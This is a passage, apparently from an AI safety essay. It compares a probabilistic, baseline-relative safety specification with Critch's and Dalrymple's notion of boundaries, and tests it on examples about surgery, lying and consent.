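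That statement doesn't use boundaries in Critch's or Dalrymple's sense. Its example of a safety specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The people affected would help decide which risks are acceptable, so this approach again starts from preferences. It gets both difficult cases right, because a successful operation leaves the patient better off than no operation, and a lie about a bridge can leave the traveller much worse off than silence. But an operation that a patient had refused would also pass if it improved their health, unless someone had thought to list operating without consent as a harm.
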